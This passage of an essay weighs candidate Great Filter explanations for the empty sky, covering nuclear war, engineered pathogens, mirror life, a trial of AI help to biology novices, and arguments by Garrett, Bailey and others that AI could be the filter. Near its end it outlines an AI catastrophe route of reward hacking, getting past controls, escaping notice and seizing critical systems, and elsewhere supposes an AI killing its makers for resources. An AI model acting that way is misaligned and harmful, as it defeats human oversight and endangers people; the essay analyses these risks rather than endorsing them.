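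On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed to talks on reducing nuclear risks. They also repeated the 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their declaration contains no steps to limit arsenals.

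The United States and Russia still warn each other before missile tests, and both run centres that can exchange urgent messages at any hour. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests bringing China into both arrangements, which would be much easier than negotiating arms limits. These measures make a government less likely to mistake a test for an attack, though they don't reduce the number of warheads.

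### A near miss and a yearly risk

Jiang and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as a near miss. On 27 October, US Navy ships found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to signal that it should surface. The Americans didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had been out of contact with Moscow, and its crew were exhausted by the heat. One officer on board later recalled that the captain thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped to calm him, and B-59 surfaced. Other veterans doubt that the captain came so close to firing.

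Such stories are hard to turn into a probability, because nobody knows what would have happened if Arkhipov had been on another submarine or how the Americans would have responded to the torpedo. But the incident shows that a war could start without any government choosing it. Advice from AI systems could make this more likely if it leaves commanders less time to reconsider.

*Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* puts the yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1%, a figure taken from two quantitative models. If the chance is p each year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

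| Yearly chance of war | Chance of at least one war in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 39% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 2% | 87% |
| 3% | 95% |

The risk of nuclear war accumulates for as long as the weapons exist. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of a war is about 10% over a decade and just over 50% over a 70-year lifetime.

We can check these rates against the historical record. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the 77 years since have passed without a nuclear war. At 3% a year, the chance of that was about 10%, so the true average has probably been lower. At 1% the chance was 46%, so the record would be unsurprising, though it would be even less surprising at 0.1%. Observation selection effects matter less here than for extinction, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

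### Could survivors rebuild?

In the worst case in the famine table, about a billion people are still alive and fed at the end of the second year. The world had roughly that many people around 1800, when Britain was already industrialising. The estimate leaves out deaths from fallout, disease and fighting over food, so the number of survivors could be much lower. Humanity would probably still survive, and the question for the Great Filter is whether the survivors could rebuild.

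Survivors would start with much that their ancestors lacked, including seeds and livestock that farmers spent thousands of years breeding, libraries, and enormous quantities of refined metal in ruined cities. Even without textbooks, they would remember that germs cause disease and that a magnet turning inside a coil of wire makes electricity.

Survivors of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would lack most of the people and factories that keep modern technology working. A hospital scanner or a computer chip needs parts and skills from hundreds of companies, many of them in other countries, so most complicated machines would stop working as spare parts ran out. Farmers would have less fertiliser and fuel. The fossil fuels that powered the first industrial revolution would also be harder to get, because people have already extracted much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach.

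The best argument that survivors would recover is that they would have plenty of time. If only a million people survived and their numbers grew by 0.1% a year, far slower than today's rate, they would reach a billion in about 6,900 years. If the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 87,000 per year, as humanity's long survival suggests, they would have at least a 92% chance of avoiding natural extinction for that long. The true chance may be lower, because a small population is more vulnerable. People also invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests survivors who lost it could invent it again.

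We can be less confident that industry would recover. The industrial revolution happened only once, and other countries then copied it, so we can't use history to estimate how likely a second one would be. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of its people, but the survivors still had working towns, governments and trade. A society without cheap coal could use charcoal and water power, and Brazilian ironworks still burn charcoal. But growing enough wood takes land, and a second industrial revolution might be much slower than the first. These obstacles wouldn't prevent recovery altogether, and some coal remains close to the surface.

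A second catastrophe during the recovery might be more dangerous. Survivors of a nuclear war would be poorly equipped to deal with a new disease, for example. They might also rebuild nuclear weapons long before they rebuilt everything else.

Preparation could make collapse less likely. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from foods that people could produce after a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot. Its main uncertainties include how much industry, energy supply and trade would survive. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* considers which frost-resistant crops could feed New Zealand if all its trade were cut off. The country would also have to manage without imported fuel and machinery.

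### Why an engineered disease could be worse

*Extinction of the human species* reports that the 1918 influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population, and that by one estimate epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas after Europeans arrived. But it found no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone by itself. Disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

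Natural selection favours germs that spread, whether or not they kill. People who die quickly, or are too ill to leave their beds, usually have fewer chances to infect others, which limits how deadly a germ is likely to become. This limit is loose, since smallpox killed about three in ten of those who caught it and still spread for centuries. An engineer could try to make a germ more harmful directly, even if such a germ would never have evolved.

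An engineered pathogen could cause a collapse without infecting everyone. In one scenario, a severe outbreak leaves too few people at work to supply food, water and power or to enforce the law. The breakdown could then kill more people than the disease.

More than 180 countries have agreed to ban biological weapons, though some states have broken the ban. A government thinking of using such a weapon has to worry about retaliation and about the disease reaching its own people. A group that wants to end the world has neither worry. Such groups are rare, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was one. It tried to use anthrax as a weapon in the 1990s and failed, despite having money and trained scientists. It later killed people with nerve gas.

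The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose that one person in ten million would release a deadly pathogen in any given year if they could. If a thousand people have the means, the yearly chance of a release is about 1 in 10,000. If a million have them, it is nearly 10%. These numbers are invented, and people with advanced training in biology are not a random sample of the population, but they show why a technology can become more dangerous as it gets cheaper, even if nobody's intentions change. Some people conclude that only global surveillance could keep us safe.

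Expert opinion on the risk of extinction varies widely, from "extremely low" to 1 in 30 over the coming century.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth uses only one form of each. Its proteins, for instance, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout.

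In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect one or be unable to break it down. This could be true in animals and plants as well as people. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it could find enough food in the wild, it might spread through soil and water and kill a wide range of species.

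Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the group thought that doing so was probably at least a decade away. It is also uncertain how well one would grow outside a laboratory. But an outdoor test could be irreversible, and many of the medical benefits of mirror molecules don't require a whole organism, so halting work on mirror bacteria would sacrifice little.

The biologists' warning came encouragingly early, before the technology existed or any government or company depended on it. By contrast, scientists identified the danger of nuclear winter almost four decades after the first atomic bombs, when governments had already built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

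### Does AI help beginners?

Artificial intelligence could make dangerous biology accessible to more people by explaining laboratory work to those with no training. AI models now outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge, but these tests don't measure the ability to do experiments.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and they had eight weeks in a real laboratory without teachers. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone attempted five tasks that used harmless materials and stood in for the skills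 needed to make a virus.

The researchers chose their main measure in advance: how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so there was no sign that AI helped. AI seemed more useful for keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, although that gap could have arisen by chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

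So few people finished that the main comparison could have missed a substantial effect. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. The range includes no benefit but makes a very large benefit for beginners unlikely. People with AI also got further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

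The trial is a limited guide to the danger. Participants did the steps separately and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a real attempt would be harder. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and both the models and people's skill at using them have improved since. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer.

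Developers' assessments in 2026 were more cautious, though the companies were evaluating their own products. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, as "High" capability in biology, a level at which it requires extra safeguards. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards, but that it hadn't reached the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. These findings are compatible with the trial because they concern newer models and, in Anthropic's case, attackers with far more skill and money than the trial's participants.

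### Stopping an outbreak

An outbreak grows when each infected person infects more than one other on average, and it dies out when the average stays below one. A disease in which each case leads to three more will disappear if people prevent just over two-thirds of infections. Several measures can achieve this together. If cleaner air prevents half of the infections and masks prevent 40% of the rest, the average drops from 3 to 0.9.

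**Early detection** gives the other measures time to work. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found 30 days sooner is 64 times smaller. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage without waiting for anyone to feel ill or see a doctor. It is hard to pick out a new threat from the many harmless microbes in every sample, and to keep funding the search in years when it finds nothing.

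**Air disinfection** works even if no one has identified the disease. Ventilation and filters remove germs from indoor air, and ultraviolet lamps kill them. One type, far-UVC, uses a wavelength that barely penetrates the skin or eyes, so it may be safe to leave on in occupied rooms. It performs well in test chambers, but there is much less evidence from ordinary buildings. The lamps can also produce some ozone. None of these methods would stop a disease that spreads through food or water.

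Vaccine development has become much faster. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. An international programme aims to cut that to 100 days. AI may help with the design, but testing and manufacturing take most of the time. Even at 100 days, vaccines alone would be too slow against a severe disease that spreads quickly.

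**DNA-synthesis screening** is meant to prevent attacks. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In most countries screening is voluntary, so careful companies bear a cost that their competitors can avoid. A legal requirement for all suppliers would remove that disadvantage.

Most of these defences would also help against natural diseases, so they are worth having even if nobody ever attempts an attack. But the best protection against mirror life is not to create it, because vaccines might not work against an organism that the immune system can barely recognise, and clean indoor air would not protect crops or forests.

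### Applying the four requirements

Nuclear war easily meets the requirement that a filter must strike before a civilisation expands to other stars. Humans built atomic bombs twelve years before they launched the first satellite, and other civilisations may well learn to split atoms before they can travel between stars.

It could also reach nearly every civilisation, if the risk never went away. Take a civilisation that needs 10,000 years to get to the stars and has a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. It would fight about a hundred such wars on the way, so hardly any civilisation would avoid them. The result then depends on how often a war is the end:

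| Wars that permanently end a civilisation | Civilisations that get through 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| about 1 in 2 | 1 in 10²¹, the whole filter |

Nuclear war could explain the empty sky only if civilisations never recovered from about half of all nuclear wars. That is hard to reconcile with a worst-case estimate in which a billion people survive. The calculation also assumes that no civilisation ever makes itself safer. If the yearly risk of nuclear war started at 1% and halved every century, about a quarter of civilisations would never fight one, and they could expand even if every nuclear war were fatal.

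Engineered pathogens may be a more frequent danger than nuclear war, because more people could start a pandemic than a war. They also come early enough to be the Great Filter, since we are learning to engineer life long before we can settle other planets. But to prevent recovery, a disease would have to reach everybody, including people on remote islands and ships at sea. One that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people and, unlike a war, would not damage buildings, tools or libraries. Several diseases together, or a disease after a war, would be harder to survive.

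Something like mirror life fits the third requirement much better, because it could remain in the environment permanently and destroy the food that survivors needed to rebuild. To account for the filter, though, nearly every civilisation would have to create such an organism and let it escape. Our scientists noticed the danger in advance. If even one civilisation in a hundred did the same and acted on it, mirror life would reduce the number of civilisations by a factor of only about 100.

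As with overheating, something will be left to expand only if the civilisation has already built machines that can carry on without it. Nuclear war might destroy those machines and the factories that made them, but pathogens cannot infect machines.

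## Artificial intelligence as an explanation of the empty sky

A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, could kill everyone on its home planet and then settle the Galaxy itself. Its engineering might then be visible across the sky even though its makers were dead. This makes AI harder to use as an explanation of the empty sky than asteroids, nuclear war or disease, which can destroy a civilization but can't go on to build starships.

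### Garrett's argument

The best-known case for AI as the Great Filter comes from Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Britain. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, starts by assuming that other technological civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that all of them develop AI early on. His argument then has four steps:

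1. AI becomes dangerous before it is superintelligent. Rival groups build it into weapons and defence systems, which make decisions so fast that a conflict could escalate into nuclear war before anyone meant it to.
2. A civilisation that avoids such a war goes on to build a superintelligence, which doesn't need its makers. They take up energy and space that it could use for computing, and it could get rid of them, perhaps by releasing an engineered virus.
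3. Settling several planets would help, because one settlement could fail while the others learned from it. But spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and the fragility of bodies, whereas AI is mostly a problem of computing. Superintelligence might take a few decades, and self-sustaining settlements could take centuries.
4. The catastrophe therefore comes first, and a civilisation stays detectable for only 100 to 200 years.

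Garrett puts this lifetime into the Drake equation as L. He multiplies the astronomical terms to get about 0.1 suitable planets a year, and assumes that one in ten of those eventually produces a civilisation that uses radio. He considers the first figure fairly reliable but calls the second highly optimistic, since biologists suggest values many powers of ten smaller. Together the two figures give 0.01 new civilisations a year, or one every century, so the number detectable at any time is N ≈ 0.01 × L. With L between 100 and 200 years, that is only one or two civilisations in the Galaxy.

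Radio astronomers would probably miss so few civilizations, because large radio telescopes see only a small patch of sky at once and, as Garrett notes, would struggle to pick up radio leakage like ours even from nearby stars. He concludes that the silence is consistent with civilizations being short-lived, and that governments should urgently regulate AI, although he doubts that they can do it well.

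### Bailey's process of elimination

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, reaches a similar view by ruling out the alternatives. He teaches at the US National Intelligence University and wrote the essay for people who work in intelligence. He sets aside natural disasters because humanity's long survival shows that they rarely cause extinction. He thinks climate change is slow enough for a civilisation to have time to respond. Nuclear weapons are difficult to make, and the governments that have them understand what a war would do. AI is spreading much faster, and nobody fully understands how it works, so he considers it the most likely candidate.

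Bailey's account of how AI could end a civilisation relies on what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls the second species argument. An advanced AI would in effect be another intelligent species on our planet, as we were for the Neanderthals, who died out. Bailey uses two ideas from Bostrom to answer the objection that an AI might be friendly or indifferent to power. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not share our values. Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

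Bailey's argument by elimination is weakest on past filters. He rejects the possibility that life rarely begins, because it would make Earth special, and we should normally assume that our planet is typical. But anyone who asks how often life begins lives on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are. Bailey describes this selection bias himself when he discusses asteroid craters. If he also accounted for it when considering the origin of life, a past filter would remain possible, and he would have shown at most that AI is the most likely future filter.

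### A short lifetime is not the only way to be alone

Garrett's calculation shows that AI could account for the silence, but the silence doesn't require civilisations to be short-lived. The number of detectable civilisations (N) is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long they last (L), so a low rate can also make N small. The table uses Garrett's figure of 0.1 suitable planets a year and varies only the share that produce a civilisation and how long it lasts.

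| Suitable planets that produce a civilisation | New civilisations a year | L in years | Detectable now (N) | Total in ten billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (Garrett) | 0.01 | 150 | 1.5 | 100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00001 | 150,000 | 1.5 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10⁻⁸ | 150 million | 1.5 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10⁻¹¹ | 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A radio survey can't distinguish between the first three rows. In the last row, a civilisation lasts for a billion years, but the Galaxy is still silent because there has probably never been another civilisation in it. Nobody knows which row is right, since estimates for the origin of life alone vary by far more than the nine powers of ten between the top and bottom rows.

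Even at Garrett's own rate, the silence is poor evidence that civilisations last as little as 200 years. If they lasted 100,000 years, about 1,000 would exist now, the same number as in Crawford's example, where a silent radio sky was unsurprising. Garrett's figure for L comes from his forecast of AI and spaceflight, and the search results are only consistent with it.

### A hundred million civilisations and no exceptions

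The last column of the table creates a bigger problem for Garrett. At 0.01 new civilisations a year, about 100 million would have arisen in the Galaxy over ten billion years. Even if the early Galaxy was too violent for life during the first half of that period, there would still have been 50 million. The Great Filter has to explain why none of them expanded visibly, including those that died out long before Earth had radio telescopes.

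By the earlier rule for failed strategies, if all 10⁸ civilisations failed, each is unlikely to have had more than about a 3 in 10⁸ chance of getting through. An AI catastrophe that stopped 99.9999% of them would be far deadlier than almost anyone fears, yet it would still leave a hundred to settle the Galaxy. Counting other galaxies raises the required failure rate further. If civilisations arose as often there, the three million galaxies in the infrared search described earlier would have produced some 3 × 10¹⁴ of them, none of which completely enclosed its galaxy.

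Garrett writes that all technological civilisations will probably misjudge the effects of AI. "Probably" is too weak to explain the empty sky. If one in a thousand of a hundred million civilisations judged the effects correctly, and one in a thousand of those managed to act on it, a hundred would still survive. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) also questions the word, since we have only our own outlook to judge from.

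AI is an odd candidate for such a uniform filter because we can see the danger coming. In the discussion below Raiden's *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016), James Miller argues that a filter is more likely to be something that most industrial species do and none of them fears. His example is a quirk of physics that makes the first radio destroy the planet. He also asks what would stop a species from spreading into space if its planet had a single, very long-lived ruler who could ban AI research.

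Raiden, a pseudonymous writer, has a reasonable explanation of how AI could defeat even careful civilisations. Perhaps there is a complicated proof that a certain design is safe, and it persuades nearly every careful researcher but contains a well-hidden flaw. Caution would then not protect them, and civilisations with very different politics could all make the same mistake. This would also explain why AI might be a more universal filter than nuclear war, which a peaceful species might avoid altogether. The explanation is possible, but it accounts for the empty sky only if not even a tiny minority of civilisations took a safer route.

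AI could be only part of the filter. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) notes that a single filter would have to work almost without fail throughout the universe, and suggests that the explanation may instead be the low odds of surviving many dangers. Four independent dangers that each stopped 99 in 100 civilisations would together stop all but one in 100 million. AI could be one of the four if the civilisations it stopped never recovered and left behind nothing that expanded into space.

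### The machines should be visible

An AI that replaced its makers would be a catastrophe for them, but from a distance it would look like any other expanding civilisation. *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (Hanson, 2021) defines the filter, without mentioning biology, as whatever keeps dead matter from becoming a civilisation "big and visible on astronomical scales".

Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, developed the point from an aside in one of Hanson's blog posts, that the disaster ahead of us "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Lewis adds that such an AI would itself be the lasting, expanding life that we fail to see. In an earlier posting of the essay, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, Lewis credits Grace with a more thorough treatment and argues that the more confident you are that most of the filter lies ahead,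 the less you should expect an expanding AI to destroy us. He also argues that if you are sure such an AI is the main danger, you should think the filter is mostly behind us.

This argument came from people who took the danger of AI seriously. According to one reply to the earlier posting, researchers at the Singularity Institute had always believed, as far as its writer knew, that unfriendly AI makes the empty sky harder to explain. The institute was then one of the few organisations working on AI as an existential risk.

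In *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that a civilisation with AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must strike before a civilisation can build AI. If AI is easy to build, we are already close to building it, so nearly all of the filter must be behind us. Otherwise, AI must be hard to build, which was easier to believe in 2014 than it is now.

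Armstrong's argument leaves a small gap between our stage and the first powerful AI. Some other technology could destroy civilisations in that gap, but to explain the empty sky it would have to come just before AI on nearly every planet, and there is no reason to expect different species to make discoveries in the same order. A more serious weakness is the step from "could colonise" to "would colonise", which most replies to the argument challenge.

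Garrett accepts much of this. He writes that a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy even if the journeys were long. He then takes the absence of such civilisations as further evidence for a filter that stops everyone within a few centuries. But that absence is evidence against the filter being a superintelligence that removes its makers. Centauri Dreams raises the same difficulty, pointing out that searches for technosignatures should detect a machine culture's activities, and so far none has.

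The reasons for expecting AI to kill its makers are also in tension with the reasons for expecting it to stay at home. In Garrett's account, the superintelligence kills its makers for their energy and space, and Bailey also predicts, from instrumental convergence, that it will acquire resources. A single planet intercepts less than a billionth of its star's light. An AI that would exterminate a species for a little more energy has an obvious reason to collect the rest of that light, and then to expand to other stars.

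Bailey comes close to combining the two. He suggests that the filter might be a hostile AI from elsewhere that moves through the cosmos and destroys any biological rivals it notices. This would protect the AI from competition, but it would still have to travel and operate across the Galaxy for billions of years without leaving traces we could see.

Any explanation of the empty sky that relies on AI must also account for survivors who might rebuild. An AI that stays in control can prevent its makers from ever recovering, but it could then expand into space itself. If the AI disappears, it can't expand, but it also can't stop survivors from rebuilding. Each reply below proposes a different solution to this problem.

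### An AI that dies in the war it starts

Garrett's first step avoids the visibility objection. If military AI sets off a nuclear war before superintelligence exists, the war could destroy the computers as well as their makers, leaving nothing to settle the Galaxy. The timing is also plausible, because armies can use fairly simple AI long before anyone can reach another star.

This is nuclear war with a new trigger, so it has the same problem as an explanation, which is that civilisations may recover. Faster decisions could make wars more frequent without making each one more likely to end a civilisation permanently. Suppose half of all such wars did so, a far higher share than the famine estimates suggest. It would still take about 27 wars per civilisation to stop all but one in 10⁸. Perhaps two would fit in Garrett's window of 100 to 200 years. For two wars to be enough, each would need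 a 99.99% chance of ending the civilisation permanently.

A longer series of wars, with recoveries in between, would be easier to believe. But then civilisations would last much longer than 200 years, and each recovery would give them another chance to keep AI away from their weapons.

### An AI that kills its makers and then fails

Raiden proposes that most badly designed AIs may be unstable. An AI might have goals that contradict each other, or that change whenever it examines them. Its goals might also depend on a mistaken picture of the world, and stop making sense as it learns more physics. Most systems like this would just crash. A few might become very powerful before they broke down, and do something insane that destroyed themselves and the civilisation around them.

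The commenter turchin replied that such an AI might first build simple self-copying probes. Because these would not modify themselves, they would avoid the confusion that ruined their maker and keep spreading after it was gone. Even machines that could only drift from comet to comet might fill the Galaxy in about a billion years. Raiden answered that an AI would probably acquire destructive technology well before it could build a working probe, and that any probe clever enough to colonise other systems might break down in the same way.

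That answer requires an AI that can kill everyone, including people in bunkers and submarines, but fails before it can send out anything that copies itself. A slightly weaker AI would leave survivors, who would rebuild with a good idea of what went wrong, while a slightly stronger or more stable one would send its machines into space. Some AIs might well fall within this narrow range, but if 10⁸ civilisations have built them, practically all must have done so to leave the sky empty.

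An AI may be able to kill people before it can build a working interstellar probe. Killing people requires only a pathogen or existing weapons, whereas a probe must repair itself for thousands of years and then make complicated parts out of raw rock. Nobody has built such a machine. Of the AI filters, this one best explains why nothing is left behind. Its main weakness is that it requires every civilisation's AI to fail at about the same point.

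### An AI with no reason to leave

The astronomer Sergey Popov proposed a gentler explanation in a Russian science newspaper in May 2026. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, by Sergey Ivliev, Popov expects civilisations to become so complicated that they hand their largest decisions to AI. If people want to settle the Galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI would see no point in it. The filter would then be a sensible decision not to expand, and a civilisation could survive comfortably under AI management until its star burned out.

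Ivliev agrees that an AI might reject expansion for prestige, but he argues that whether expansion is rational depends on what the AI is trying to achieve. Any civilisation that values its own survival has a reason to keep copies of itself elsewhere. He expresses this as pV > c. Here p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it puts on surviving, and c is the cost of a backup programme as a share of its energy budget. (The formula is only a sketch, since the two sides need a common unit before anyone can compare them.)

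His case depends on c being tiny. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which is what humanity uses in a little over two seconds. Ivliev imagines launching one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to reach every star within 100 light-years. Each launch would take less than a ten-millionth of the energy we now use in a year, before counting losses in the engine and the fuel needed to slow down. It would be harder to build a 10-kilogram probe that could do anything useful when it arrived.

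The need to survive local disasters is a good reason for a rational AI to send out some probes, but it doesn't show that the AI would expand visibly. Suppose each site has a one-in-ten chance of being destroyed over some long period, and the risks are independent. With ten sites, the chance of losing all of them is one in ten billion. An AI that cares only about safety could stop there, with only a handful of stars settled. It would need another goal to keep expanding, one that more resources always help it achieve, such as running as many minds or calculations as possible.

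Other writers have suggested why even an AI that sought a lot of computing power might not spread through space. In John Smart's transcension hypothesis, advanced civilisations turn inwards, towards ever denser and more efficient computers. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggested that such civilisations might be waiting for the universe to cool, because a given amount of energy will then do more computing. Ivliev replies that neither idea rules out probes that take few resources to send. Stars also burn fuel during the wait, so an AI that planned to use that fuel later would have a reason to go and collect it now.

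Competition gives an AI another reason to expand. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, reviews the economic arguments for expansion. In one of them, James Miller and D. Felton argue that a peaceful species should expect an aggressive one to evolve somewhere eventually, and may want to settle its neighbourhood first as a defence. This reasoning would also apply to an AI that wanted only to be left alone.

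Popov's explanation meets the second requirement, since the AI takes charge before anyone leaves for the stars. It meets the third and fourth only if the AI stays in charge, never changes its mind, and prevents everyone else from leaving. The first is the hardest to meet, because the orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone won't lead different AIs to the same goals. If even one AI in a million had goals that more resources would always help it achieve, Garrett's 10⁸ civilisations would have produced a hundred of them.

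### An AI that spreads quietly

Ivliev thinks a successful AI would expand without making itself obvious. His threshold is the point at which a civilisation can run, repair and extend its industry away from its home planet with little biological help, and he guesses that we are 50 to 200 years from it. Beyond that point, a civilisation could send out small machines that hibernate, rarely transmit and make only a few copies of themselves. At 1% of the speed of light, they could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years. If each successful probe made two or three others, a million to a billion could be in place within a few million years.

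Such machines would have reason to be discreet. Uncontrolled copying is dangerous to whoever starts it, and an AI might also keep a low profile to avoid disturbing living planets or attracting rivals.

One way to test this idea is to search the Solar System for such machines. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes a project that uses AI to search images of the Moon for artefacts, with models that have already found debris from human missions, and notes that much of the Solar System remains unexamined. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests looking for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium in the Moon's surface. Nuclear reactors would have left these, and a probe that built copies of itself there might have needed such reactors. Traces of asteroid mining would be much harder to tell from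 natural damage.

Finding quiet machines would explain the empty sky only if all of them had stayed quiet. The low end of Ivliev's estimate is a million probes. If they have been in place for a billion years, that gives 10¹⁵ probe-years in which none has begun dismantling planets or surrounding stars with collectors, so each probe's yearly chance of doing so must be below about 3 in 10¹⁵. Ivliev expects the makers to inspect their probes and keep the power to shut them down. But an order to a probe on the far side of the Galaxy could take tens of thousands of years to arrive, and by then a faulty probe could have made many copies of itself.

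Ivliev thinks the simplest explanation for the empty sky is that no old civilisation within reach of us ever crossed his threshold. He doesn't claim that the Galaxy is full of silent AI, because quiet probes should have left at least a few traces here. His proposal therefore still needs a filter before that threshold, and that filter could just as easily be the origin of life as a disaster with AI.

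### An AI that arrives with its own light

Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggest that an AI could expand at almost the speed of light, giving others little warning. A probe that crossed the whole Galaxy at 99.9% of light speed would arrive only about a century after the light from its launch. Every young civilisation would see an empty sky until shortly before the AI reached it.

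By Garrett's figures, this fails within our galaxy. A wave at that speed crosses the disc in about 100,000 years, during which only about 1,000 civilisations would have arisen. The other 99.999% arose earlier, and an AI from any of them would already be here. One commenter adds that if such waves were common, nearly all civilisations that see an empty sky would have arisen early, yet Earth formed after billions of years in which civilisations around other stars could have launched a wave.

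The idea works much better between galaxies. It is essentially Hanson and colleagues' model of loud civilisations, some or all of which could be machines that killed their makers. AI would then have destroyed many civilisations without stopping expansion from any of their planets, and an earlier filter would still be needed to explain why so few planets produce a civilisation.

### What we can infer about AI

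An AI can be an existential catastrophe without being the Great Filter. Suppose that in one universe, 90% of civilisations at our stage survive the invention of AI and expand, while 5% lose control to an AI that expands in their place. In a second universe, the two percentages are reversed. In both, 95% of civilisations at our stage give rise to visible expansion, so an empty sky is equally likely in each and doesn't help us decide which one we live in. In either universe, an empty sky implies that few civilisations have reached our stage.

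*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that if we are not unique, something must usually stop civilisations from growing without limit, and this can't be a swarm of machines that consume everything. It concludes that we should worry less about that kind of AI and more about an unknown obstacle. A reader replied that the argument assumes other civilisations exist. If we are alone, we would see the same sky, and a resource-hungry AI could still be in our future.

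The earlier worked example can show how much the empty sky should change our minds. The example started with a 50% chance of no filter, 40% of a past filter and 10% of a future one. Seeing an empty sky changed these to 0%, 80% and 20%. Suppose that without a future filter, there is a 20% chance that an AI replaces us and expands, and a 5% chance that an AI kills everyone and then fails. Suppose also that if there is a future filter, which rules out an expanding AI, there is a 10% chance that the filter is an AI that leaves nothing behind.

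| | Before looking at the sky | After finding it empty |
|---|---|---|
| An AI replaces us and expands | 18% | 16% |
| An AI destroys us and leaves nothing that expands | 5.5% | 6% |
| Either | 23.5% | 22% |

The total barely changes. Someone who agreed with Garrett might attribute nine-tenths of the future-filter hypothesis to AI instead of one-tenth, which would raise the total from 31.5% to 38%. So the empty sky can slightly raise or lower the estimate, depending on what we already believed about future filters.

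Accepting Grace's argument from the self-indication assumption would change the estimate more, because the argument puts nearly all the probability on a future filter. The chance of an expanding AI would drop almost to zero, leaving the 10% chance of one that destroys us and fails. But some other danger would then almost certainly stop us. Without that disputed assumption, the estimate depends mainly on the 20% and 5% that we chose for AI at the start, which have to come from evidence about AI on Earth.

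## The dangers and protections artificial intelligence brings on Earth

AI could cause a catastrophe on Earth by four main routes. A system might pursue goals its makers did not intend, or people might deliberately use one to do enormous harm. AI might also make wars escalate faster than leaders can control, or take over so much of the work of institutions that people gradually lose influence over them. Each route has several steps, all of which must happen to produce a catastrophe. Several of the early steps happened at real companies during 2026, but none of the final steps has happened.

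### Goals nobody intended

Developers train AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, partly by rewarding results. The first route then has five steps:

1. An agent learns to earn the reward in a way nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.
2. It is capable and persistent enough to get past the controls around it.
3. People don't notice, or don't act in time.
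4. It gains control of systems that people depend on.
5. People can't take that control back.

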